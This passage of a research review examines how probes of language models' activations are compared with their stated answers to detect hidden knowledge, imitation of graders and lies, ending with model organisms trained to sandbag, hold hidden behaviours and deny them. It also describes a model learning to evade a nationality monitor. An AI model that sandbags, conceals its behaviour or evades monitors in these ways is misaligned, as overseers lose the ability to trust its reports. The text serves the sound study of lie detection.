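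H detected agreement with the mistaken user with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma-2B, 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B. Shiromani and colleagues used the probabilities of the two possible verdicts before the model wrote its explanation as a baseline, which scored between 0.42 and 0.50. A score below 0.5 is still informative if the predictions are reversed, and the reversed baseline for Qwen would score 0.55, the same as H. Only the Gemma result looks like a useful detector. The researchers also warn that averaging blurs the stages of an explanation and that the probe may have learned features of its prompt template.

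### Calibrating before subtracting

A verdict is *calibrated* if claims that receive a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true about 70 percent of the time. Without calibration, two verdicts may differ only because their scales differ.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example. They showed Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the other half had one small change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, which is 50 percent accuracy, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Comparing the model's answers with the probe's output would show a disagreement on most of the invalid conclusions, which looks like concealment.

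However, the output probabilities already contained most of the information. The model favoured "YES" in every case, but more strongly for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. Subtracting a single constant, fitted on other arguments, from every score raised accuracy to 81 percent without access to activations.

Corrections of this kind are easiest to make in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The usual correction takes claims with known answers and fits two numbers, a and b:

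corrected log-odds = a × (raw log-odds) + b

The constant b removes a general preference for "yes" or "no", and the constant a makes the verdicts more or less confident. The probe needs its own values of a and b.

A correction fitted to the truth can hide lies. If a model answered every question falsely under pressure, a correction fitted to the truth on those answers would have a negative a, which would turn each lie into the right answer and remove the divergences. Fitting the correction on neutral questions avoids this, but the correction may not carry over to pressured ones. In Villuri and colleagues' tests, a constant fitted to one wording gave 77 to 83 percent accuracy on wordings with a similar bias, but only 63 to 75 percent where the bias differed a lot. Researchers could instead add control claims that the model has no incentive to lie about to the pressured prompt, and estimate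 the bias from those.

### Why one number is not enough

Let p be the calibrated probability from the probe that a claim is true, and q the calibrated probability from the model's answer. The divergence score is the difference between their log-odds:

D = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here are three cases with invented numbers, all for a claim that is in fact true:

| Case | Probe (p) | Answer (q) | Calculation | D |
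|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 − (−2.94) | 5.9 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 − (−2.94) | 3.1 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.94 − (−0.20) | 3.1 |

In case A, the probe's verdict and the model's stated answer contradict each other, both with high confidence. Either a lie by the model or a high-confidence error by the probe could produce this result.

B and C have the same score but need different explanations. In B, the model confidently rejects a true claim, while the probe's output barely favors either true or false. That looks more like overconfident guessing than concealment. In C, the probe's output strongly favors true, but the model is close to undecided, so it may be hedging or failing to use information it has. Subtracting plain probabilities wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since both differences are 0.5, so researchers need to report p and q alongside D.

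### Three kinds of disagreement in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Liu and colleagues made this distinction in 2023, when several researchers had begun to describe gaps between probes and answers as lying. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false assertions written by crowdworkers (CREAK). For each model and question set, they trained a linear probe on last-layer activations. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts from the probe, the model's answers, and a weighted average of their probabilities.

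| Questions | Model | Answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe won every time. It is tempting to conclude that, if answers are right 70 percent of the time and a probe 75 percent, the model conceals the truth on the other 5 percent. But the probe might equally be right on 20 percent of questions where the answer is wrong, and wrong on 15 percent where the answer is right. The averages can't distinguish these possibilities, so Liu and colleagues plotted the two probabilities for every question and sorted the disagreements into three classes:

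- *Confabulation*: the answer is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, as in case B.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe and the answer do well on different questions. Case C would belong here, and so would its reverse, in which the answer is confidently right and the probe is unsure.
- *"Deception"*: the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong, as in case A. They kept the word in quotation marks because such a pattern is necessary for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another, but doesn't prove it.

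On BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors and the models' answers were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed those results. A general preference for "true" or "false", like the one Villuri and colleagues later corrected with one constant, could produce the same pattern.

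Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. The probes' probabilities matched how often they were right, while the models' own probabilities were reasonably well calibrated only on SciQ. This difference is unsurprising, because the probes were trained on labelled examples. When the researchers also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. In a talk about the work, Liu and colleagues reported the same kind of result for a probe trained for consistency rather than on labels.

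The combined column is evidence against treating the probe as the model's real opinion. If the probe had captured all the model's information about a question, averaging in the answer could only have added noise. For GPT-J on SciQ, averaging added 1.9 points, so the answers contained correct information that the linear probe had missed.

The study used only linear probes and a single prompt template per experiment, on models that were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate deception. Its figures are weak evidence of how often a current model lies. The three classes are more durable because they depend only on the two probabilities and the right answer.

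### Hidden knowledge

Even if most disagreements aren't lies, a model could still know more than it expresses. To define this precisely, Gekhman and colleagues take each method of scoring answers and compute K, the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the method scores the right one higher.

*External* scores use only the model's output probabilities, and *internal* scores can also use its activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

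The study's example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked only three pairs correctly (K = 0.375), with "BMW" first at 0.76. P(True) ranked five correctly (K = 0.625), and the probe ranked all eight correctly (K = 1).

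The questions in the full experiment were about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and each had one clear answer that was hard to guess. Another language model graded the 1,000 sampled answers to each question. The researchers compared the probe with P(True) and with the probability of the answer text, both raw and adjusted for length. The relative gap between the probe and the best external score was 14 percent for Llama, 48 percent for Mistral and 57 percent for Gemma. In a smaller test with 200 answers per question, the gap was 12.5 percent for Qwen3-32B.

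On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. These include the 9 percent of all questions on which the probe ranked the correct answer first after the researchers added it. On 7.2 percent of all questions, the probe did this even though the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

The added answer comes from a database, while its competitors come from the model, so a probe might score it higher because the name is written more tidily rather than because of what the model knows. A check for memorization makes this less likely. Classifiers trained only on the words, or on the tokens' initial embeddings, did no better than guessing on new questions, while the probe classified 64 percent of answers correctly. The test questions also excluded people and works that appeared in the training questions.

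But 64 percent is a weak basis for judging a single answer, and a high K doesn't mean the probe is confident in the correct one. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked the answers perfectly, with the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", first. But it scored that answer only 0.465, so at the usual threshold of 0.5 it would classify all six answers as wrong. The model's stated confidence in the same answer, P(True), was 0.98. A model that hides what it knows would show the opposite pattern, with a higher internal score than stated confidence.

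The practical gain was also modest. Picking the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Adding the correct answers missing from the samples would have raised it to 32.0 percent. The gain was limited mainly by the model's failure to produce some correct answers, which Gekhman and colleagues compare to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They suggest that training after the initial stage may concentrate probability on one answer and leave other plausible ones with almost none.

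### How much of the gap needs a probe

Villuri and colleagues argue that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output probabilities. In their logic task, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of the output probabilities by 0.076 for the 0.6B model and by only 0.008 for the 8B model. Cho and colleagues found similar results on three standard question sets, where Qwen2-7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 and their probe had 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was large only on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, where P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 and the probe had 0.93.

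A constant bias can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. The probe's advantage in training might still explain it, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same labels.

It's also unclear how much of a probe's success depends on the particular model's knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this by predicting whether a model's answers are correct, either from its own activations or from another model's. It reports almost no difference on ordinary samples of questions. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent, and in mathematics they had none. Models therefore seem to have some private knowledge of facts, but a probe can do well mostly by detecting which questions are easy for models in general.

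Probes also often miss one type of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a strong, real association, since Obama lived there. A model that invents a birthplace for someone obscure has nothing to recall. The paper separates the two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the person's name and measuring how much the prediction changes. In Llama-3-8B, detectors told the second kind of error from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 for the first kind, because the model's activations for an answer like "Chicago" resemble those for correct recall. A probe may therefore classify a familiar falsehood as true. If the model then correctly says that Obama was born in Honolulu, the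 divergence comes from the probe's error.

### Sorting the causes of one divergence

Suppose a user insists that Sting is a police officer and the model agrees, giving the claim a probability of 0.95. The probe gives it 0.05, and both probabilities are calibrated. The possible causes of this gap are poor calibration on this wording, a failure to retrieve the fact, a persona, sycophancy, a lie, and a probe error. Six changes to the test can each rule out some of these causes.

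1. **Re-ask neutrally**, in a new conversation and without the user's opinion. If the model now answers "no", it can retrieve the fact, which rules out a failure to retrieve. If it still answers "yes", sycophancy towards this user isn't the cause. To separate sycophancy from other motives, keep the user and change the opinion, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does with its paired questions. A model that now agrees that Sting is a chef is following the user.
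2. **Reword the question.** Swap the order of "yes" and "no", or ask for a sentence. If the answer survives, a quirk of one prompt didn't cause it, which makes poor calibration less likely. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and order, and accuracy fell almost in step with the size of the bias towards one answer. But reordering the options left every one of the smallest model's answers at "YES", so this step can miss a strong bias.
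3. **Negate the claim.** A model that answers "yes" to both "Is Sting a police officer?" and "Is it false that Sting is a police officer?" has a preference for "yes". If that preference adds the same amount to the log-odds each time, half the difference between the two log-odds removes it. With invented probabilities of 0.98 and 0.88 for "yes", the log-odds are 3.89 and 1.99. Half the difference is 0.95, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72, so the model leans only mildly towards "police officer". A confident verdict that survives this correction rules out a general yes-bias. The probe should pass the same test, and high scores for both versions mean that the probe is wrong. Small models may ignore the "not", however. When Villuri and colleagues negated their question, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 38 percent, below guessing.
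4. **Try other layers**, and a probe trained on other topics. If the reading flips, suspect an error of the probe. Gekhman and colleagues' scores were mostly stable over the last two-thirds of the layers, so a reading that appears at only one of them deserves little trust. A stable reading rules out an unlucky choice of layer, but not a false association like Obama and Chicago, which can mislead every probe in the same way.
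5. **Remove any role-play.** If the model was playing a character who believes that Sting is a police officer, and answers correctly out of character, the persona explains the answer. If the answer stays the same, the persona doesn't. The researchers should take a new internal reading as well, because a persona can shift that too.
6. **Ask a follow-up** whose answer depends on the fact, such as what Sting would bring to work. If the model says a bass guitar, it has the relevant information and an honest mistake is less likely. Some lie detectors rely on such questions. If it says handcuffs, it may sincerely believe the claim, in which case the probe is wrong, or it may be keeping up a lie.

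A lie is the best remaining explanation if the probe passes its tests, the model answers correctly both when asked neutrally and in the follow-up, and the falsehood appears only where it would serve some purpose and can't be explained by a persona or the user's opinion.

Follow-up questions shouldn't contain the correct answer. Tran collected 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice. Asking up to three more times corrected two answers, while starting a new conversation or offering the option to abstain corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 percent, depending on the phrasing. But the model also often abandoned correct answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one, so adopting the right answer after a hint isn't evidence that the model already knew it.

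Repeating a question can also distort the probe's readings. Tran trained a probe on the model's first answers and applied it unchanged to later ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model switched to the correct answer and when it stuck to a wrong one, as if the probe measured whether the answer would last. Results on Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the effect didn't hold up on new questions in four other models. Until this is clearer, it is safer to take each reading from the first answer in a new conversation.

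The procedure is weakest on persistent errors like these 81. If a model gives the same false answer in every version and an otherwise reliable probe keeps contradicting it, the model may be unable to retrieve what it has stored, the probe may be tracking some property of the claim other than its truth, or the model may be lying consistently. None of the six steps can distinguish between these explanations.

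## Using divergence to detect wrong generalization

Human grades can't show whether a model has learned to say what is true or what the grader would accept, but a reading of its internal representations might. If the model still represents the truth and has only learned the wrong rule for reporting it, an accurate reading should agree with its answers where the graders were right and differ where they were wrong. Graders make more mistakes on hard questions, so divergences should become more common as questions get harder.

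### The pattern across difficulty

Other faults produce the same trend. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions exactly as a marker would, while a probe reads what the model knows. If the reading is right with probability r, the answer is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they differ with probability r(1 − a) + a(1 − r). With invented numbers:

| Questions | Reading right | Answer right | They differ |
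|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Medium | 90% | 80% | 26% |
| Hard | 85% | 60% | 43% |

Swapping the two middle columns of the table leaves the last one unchanged, but the table then describes an honest model and a probe that learned from easy questions and gets worse on harder ones. A rising rate of divergence is therefore equally good evidence for a model that imitates its markers and for a failing probe. Retrieval failures can also become more common as questions get harder, and calibration can get worse if the hard questions have a different format.

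It is more useful to know which questions the divergences occur on. An evaluator can sort hard questions that experts have since settled by whether an ordinary marker gets them right. For the imitating model in the table, the probe's reading and the model's answer differ on 15 percent of the questions the marker gets right and 85 percent of those the marker gets wrong. For the honest model with the failing probe, the rate is 43 percent in both groups, provided the probe's errors are unrelated to the marker's. Open-ended questions add evidence, because a model that can't retrieve a name could give any of several wrong ones, while an imitator gives the name the marker would give.

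The test requires questions that are hard for the marker but not for the model. If they are hard for the model too, both the internal reading and the stated answer become less accurate, and the contrast between the groups shrinks. The test also requires someone who knows the right answers to a sample of hard questions.

### Models with a known false rule

Mallen and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown answers by choosing the false rule themselves. Their "quirky" models answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. The researchers built 12 datasets, each with a shortcut for Bob that leads to mistakes much like those of a hurried marker. For example, Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, accepts an author if the first name is right, and judges that one sentence contradicts another if it contains a word like "not" or "nobody".

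Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty. Questions about cities are harder when the population is small, questions about books when few readers have rated them, and sums when the numbers are large. For three sets of text questions, the researchers used the average error of other language models to measure difficulty.

They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a model that is truthful where people can supervise it and perhaps untruthful elsewhere. In the 2024 revision of the paper, the average AUROC on hard questions, measured against the truth, was 0.53 in Bob's contexts and 0.87 in Alice's. The best probe scored 0.79 in Bob's contexts, so the share of the gap it recovered was:

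(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The paper gives 75 percent, the figure mentioned earlier.

The best probe was a logistic regression on *contrast pairs*, the activations for a question with each of its two possible answers attached. On ordinary activations, logistic regression and the difference of means each recovered 68 percent of the gap, while Contrast-Consistent Search and the first principal component recovered 53 and 54 percent. (These four averages leave out the largest Pythia model.) The last two methods, which don't use labels, fell to 16 and 37 percent when trained on all the questions instead of only the easy ones. This is discouraging because the main reason to train without labels is to use questions nobody can label.

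In the middle layers, probes usually tracked the truth whatever the model answered, but in later layers they sometimes followed Bob's error. The label-free probes rarely did this, although they were less accurate to begin with. Replacing a single prompt format with a mixture also lowered the average share recovered for Mistral 7B from 63 to 41 percent. The share rose to 61 percent when the researchers ended each varied prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct.

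These results show that a model can follow a false rule while the truth remains readable in its activations. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. The researchers taught the false rule directly, used a form of fine-tuning that changes few weights, and put a name in the prompt to indicate which rule to apply. A model that had learned to imitate the people who grade it would have no such cue and might never use the truthful rule. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this case, in which one mechanism produces every answer and departs from the truth only on questions that people can't supervise.

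### Flagging unusual answers

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that models how a probe's outputs normally vary on Alice's easy questions. It scores each new example by its *Mahalanobis distance*, which is how far the outputs lie from their usual average, relative to their usual spread. It doesn't compare the probe's readings with the model's answers. Using the probe on contrast pairs, the detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

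The results suggest that the detector responds to more than the name "Bob", which appears in every prompt it should flag. It scored lowest on science questions (0.75), authors (0.88) and capitals (0.90), the datasets where the model's behaviour differed least between the two names.

An anomaly detector flags unusual examples, which aren't necessarily false answers, and it doesn't indicate what the right answer is. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many features and scoring rules on quirky models. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They think the approach may suit low-stakes uses, where a person can investigate or discard the flagged cases.

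### Why a probe can follow the answer

On Alice's questions, the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same. A probe trained on these questions can learn to read either one. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and isolates it in a small game.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on a task in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to a user who is an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It answers with a letter, and the code assigning letters to bit values changes on every trial, so no letter always means 1. Once the model answered every rival falsely, Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials and tested it on rival trials. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006. The true bit and the required answer are always opposites on rival trials,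 so the same probe scored 0.994 for the required answer.

Despite that low score, the activations still contained the true bit. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe had been detecting something other than the true bit.

Testing on more ally trials wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a version with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were 100 percent accurate on ally trials under one prompt but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes read the true bit at earlier layers and reversed only at later layers, which agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found in the quirky models.

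The game is much simpler than a real question. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than something the model worked out. That probe also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the jointly trained probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, but that model deceived rivals on only some trials. Joint training is also awkward for detecting wrong generalization because it requires labelled examples of the model answering falsely.

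### Common misconceptions

Researchers invented the false rule in quirky models, but human misconceptions supply one naturally, because a person marking answers will accept a misconception they share. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) collects questions that test for such misconceptions. It targets the *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is likely in the text a model learned from. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

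The best model gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model output that a mirror is glass that reflects light, while the largest output that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the wording alone doesn't explain the decline in truthfulness.

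Those scores are now out of date. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models approach the human baseline on a two-choice version of the test. The questions are still useful because they cover cases where the popular answer is false. But they are an imperfect example of wrong generalization, because a model trained on web text may have seen the false answer many times, in which case its training rewarded the error directly.

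Lin and colleagues didn't try to settle whether a model that gave a false answer "knew" the true one, which they thought would be hard to decide with the tools of the time. The comparison that Cho and colleagues published in February 2026, mentioned earlier, provides some evidence. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROCs of P(True) and their internal measure on each question set were:

| Question set | P(True) | Internal measure |
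|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Imitation of people would produce a similar pattern, with the two measures agreeing on ordinary questions and differing on questions that people often get wrong. A broken P(True) prompt can't explain the pattern, because the same prompt worked well on the other three sets. A reversed P(True) scale can't explain it either, because reversing the scale would raise the AUROC only to 0.52.

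The exact size of the gap is less certain. Elsewhere, the same paper reports P(True) for this model on TruthfulQA as 0.64. For three other models it ranged from 0.44 to 0.53, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 for probes. The internal measure was also trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, while P(True) was not.

Cho and colleagues attribute the low scores to confident error. They also tested *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. It reached only 0.58 on Qwen2-7B, because the model was nearly as consistent when wrong as when right. The model's output therefore gives little indication of a misconception. Whether the model internally represents the misconception as false depends on what the internal measure learned.

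### Truth or the style of the answers

True answers to questions about misconceptions are often worded as denials. Namjoo and colleagues tested how well an answer's wording predicts whether it is true. They took 790 TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false answer, and trained a classifier on six features of the answers' wording, including length, hedging and the number of negations. The classifier had no access to the questions but labelled 68.9 percent of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Without the negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592.

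They then had a language model write 131 new pairs about misconceptions with the cues reversed, and people checked which answers were true. The false answers were longer and contained negations and hedges, while the true ones were bare positive statements. Logistic regressions trained on nine models' activations on TruthfulQA had to pick the true answer from each pair. Five of the nine did worse than guessing, and the one for Llama-3.2-3B scored lowest, at 27 percent. On 131 ordinary factual questions, the nine scored between 53 and 68 percent, and the six wording features alone scored 60 percent.

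Removing the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the cues left 476 pairs. Training on these raised the Llama classifier's score on the reversed questions from 27 to 45 percent and the SmolLM2-1.7B classifier's score from 43 to 63 percent. The style of the answers had clearly misled both classifiers, and removing those pairs didn't fully fix the problem for Llama.

Cho and colleagues used different probes, whose AUROC of 0.93 is far above what the six features achieve. In their own checks, a probe that used only the length of an answer scored 0.54, close to guessing. When they put phrases such as "To be precise" in front of the answers, their probe still scored 0.926 on new questions. However, adding these phrases doesn't change where "not" appears in the answers, so this check can't rule out the cue that mattered most in Namjoo and colleagues' work.

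The probes' poor transfer is another reason for doubt. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the average AUROC on the three ordinary sets was between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight models. On HaluEval, a set of correct and invented answers, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to score the wrong answer higher. Cho and colleagues conclude that each dataset has a real correctness signal that points in a different direction. But style could explain part of the result. Invented answers in HaluEval average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, and the six wording features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe that gave higher scores to longer, more qualified answers would rank the invented answers above the correct ones.

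Training probes on a broader range of data seems to help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warned that probes trained on one or a few datasets may pick up spurious features. For Qwen2-7B, training on several datasets raised the average on the ordinary sets from 0.66 to 0.91, even though the training data always excluded the dataset being tested. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on plain factual statements carried over to multiple-choice questions and summaries. The most convincing test of misconceptions would therefore take a probe trained on other material and apply it to answers in which negations are balanced between true and false. If there were still a gap between the probe and P(True), it would be good evidence that the model represents the truth but reports the popular error.

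### When nothing diverges

Comparing a model's internal truth representations with its answers can detect imitation of a marker only if the model's knowledge is sound. If its knowledge has generalized wrongly along with its answers, and it represents "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as true, the two will agree, as with any honest mistake. Quirky models rule this out by design because they learn Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's errors.

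The model may also not know the correct answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 answering 14812 for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. If GPT-3 never computed the correct product, a probe could not have found it. Even in the quirky models, the AUROC on Alice's hard questions was 0.87 rather than 1, and a probe that perfectly read what those models knew would still have missed the answers they didn't know.

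Agreement between the probe and the model's answers is most misleading when the probe has also learned the marker's rule, because its readings will then match every answer, including the false ones. Testing the probe on questions that markers are known to get wrong can expose this. If its readings agree with the markers on those questions, it cannot detect imitation. Passing the test shows only that the probe works on errors people have already discovered.

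## Testing the comparison on models that lie

A wrong answer is a lie only if the model believes it to be false, so quirky models and popular misconceptions can't show how well a detector catches lies. Testing that requires a set of answers that researchers can confidently label as lies or as honest. Smith and colleagues argued in November 2025 that nobody had such a set for strategic deception, and that this was the main obstacle to progress in the field.

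### Three obstacles to labelling a lie

One obstacle is that a falsehood can be a reflex rather than an attempt to mislead. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect trying to, and training can produce something similar in a model. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then decided on the loan. Training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this to hide its reasons, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the task was so narrow.

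Researchers can tell planned deception from habit by changing what the audience seems to believe. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet when it only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

Role-play is another obstacle. In a widely used test, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on a confidential tip and then lie to its boss about it. If the model knows the boss is fictional, it may not be trying to deceive anyone. Models do seem to notice when a scenario is fictional. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written prompts from MASK, it very often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers, but it rarely did so for prompts from real users.

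An apparent lie can also be an awkward attempt to follow instructions. In one test, Gemma 3 had to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter after being told that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon. It often gave a wrong letter, then added that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to make the user believe the wrong answer would be unlikely to admit this, although Smith and colleagues allow that it may have intended to deceive the user but been unable to leave out the disclaimer.

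The third obstacle is that a prompt can change what the model believes. This may have happened when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and an instruction to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters in MASK. Similar prompts can therefore leave the model with different beliefs.

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these obstacles. They think all of them are worth pursuing and none is sufficient:

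- Detect any known falsehood, which still requires establishing what the model believes.
- Take the labels from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A model that writes down a plan to mislead is easy to label. But this method labels every unwritten lie as honest, so it can't show whether a detector works on those.
- Train a known belief into the model. Researchers then have to check that the belief took hold, which is about as hard as checking any other belief, and implausible beliefs often don't.
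- Study models that are doing real tasks, where their actions can contradict their words. Such cases also have more possible innocent explanations.
- Develop detectors on simple lies and hope that they work on complex ones. They might, but nobody can find out without examples of complex lies.

### Building models with a secret that researchers can verify

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, combined two of these approaches in June 2026. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed.

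They began by surveying seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of those teams had trained its models to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, and wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

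Many of these model organisms also start from Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself were unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version, which had not been given a hidden goal, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals. It falsely confessed on four, including when asked whether it had a hidden objective. On 11 questions about sandbagging, it made three more false confessions, while Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models made none. On questions about four other hidden behaviours, it falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 percent of the time, compared with at most 2.5 percent for two Qwen models.

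A version of Llama with a hidden objective answered "yes" when asked about a "hidden objective" but "no" when asked about a "secret objective". If a model's answers about itself are this inconsistent, its denial may be an error rather than a lie, so a detector may be right not to flag it.

Cooney and colleagues therefore started from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, newer models that write out their reasoning. They trained 13 model organisms with seven hidden behaviours between them. Some assume that the user is a woman, or a man. Others get maths questions wrong on purpose when the question is in English, avoid answers that could lead to animal suffering, praise the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically, invent citations about AI safety, or subtly promote themselves. All of them deny the behaviour when someone asks about it. The training had four steps:

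1. The researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its answers.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 generated about 2,000 questions, some to bring out the behaviour and others to mark its limits. The researchers added ordinary trivia questions.
3. The Qwen model answered the questions with the prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small edits for consistency. The researchers dropped any transcript whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.
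4. They removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the remaining transcripts.

When a user asked one of the finished models to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine word forms. When the user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and answered that it had no information about their gender.

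The models might produce this reasoning by reflex, since the training transcripts contained it. To check this, the researchers gave the models new tasks in which the secret mattered but nobody asked about it. The gender models acted on their assumption about the user's gender in 60 percent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent for Qwen 3.6. Even a perfectly consistent model might not reach 100 percent, because many tasks have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender. In an earlier study, a model that was supposed to assume the user was female assumed the user was male 23 percent of the time. The maths models reasoned about sandbagging on 94 percent of new problems.

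Cooney and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both point out that this way of verifying beliefs is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only include lies that some method has already exposed. A model whose reasoning was as false as its answers would fail the check and be excluded from the test, although people would most want to catch that model. Cooney and colleagues leave open whether beliefs that one method can expose are also easier for other methods to detect. If so, the test overstates how well all of the methods work.

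### The four detectors

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The *chain-of-thought judge* is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation and the reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the answer was a lie from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
- The *Apollo probe* follows a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Its training texts are partial factual statements that come after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive, and the probe learns to tell the two situations apart. Its score for an answer is the average over the answer's tokens.
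- The *Did-You-Lie probe* is new. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activation at its "yes" or "no". In the training data, the model names the country a city is in under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep it up. "No" therefore follows both honest answers and lies, and the probe has to find some other difference.
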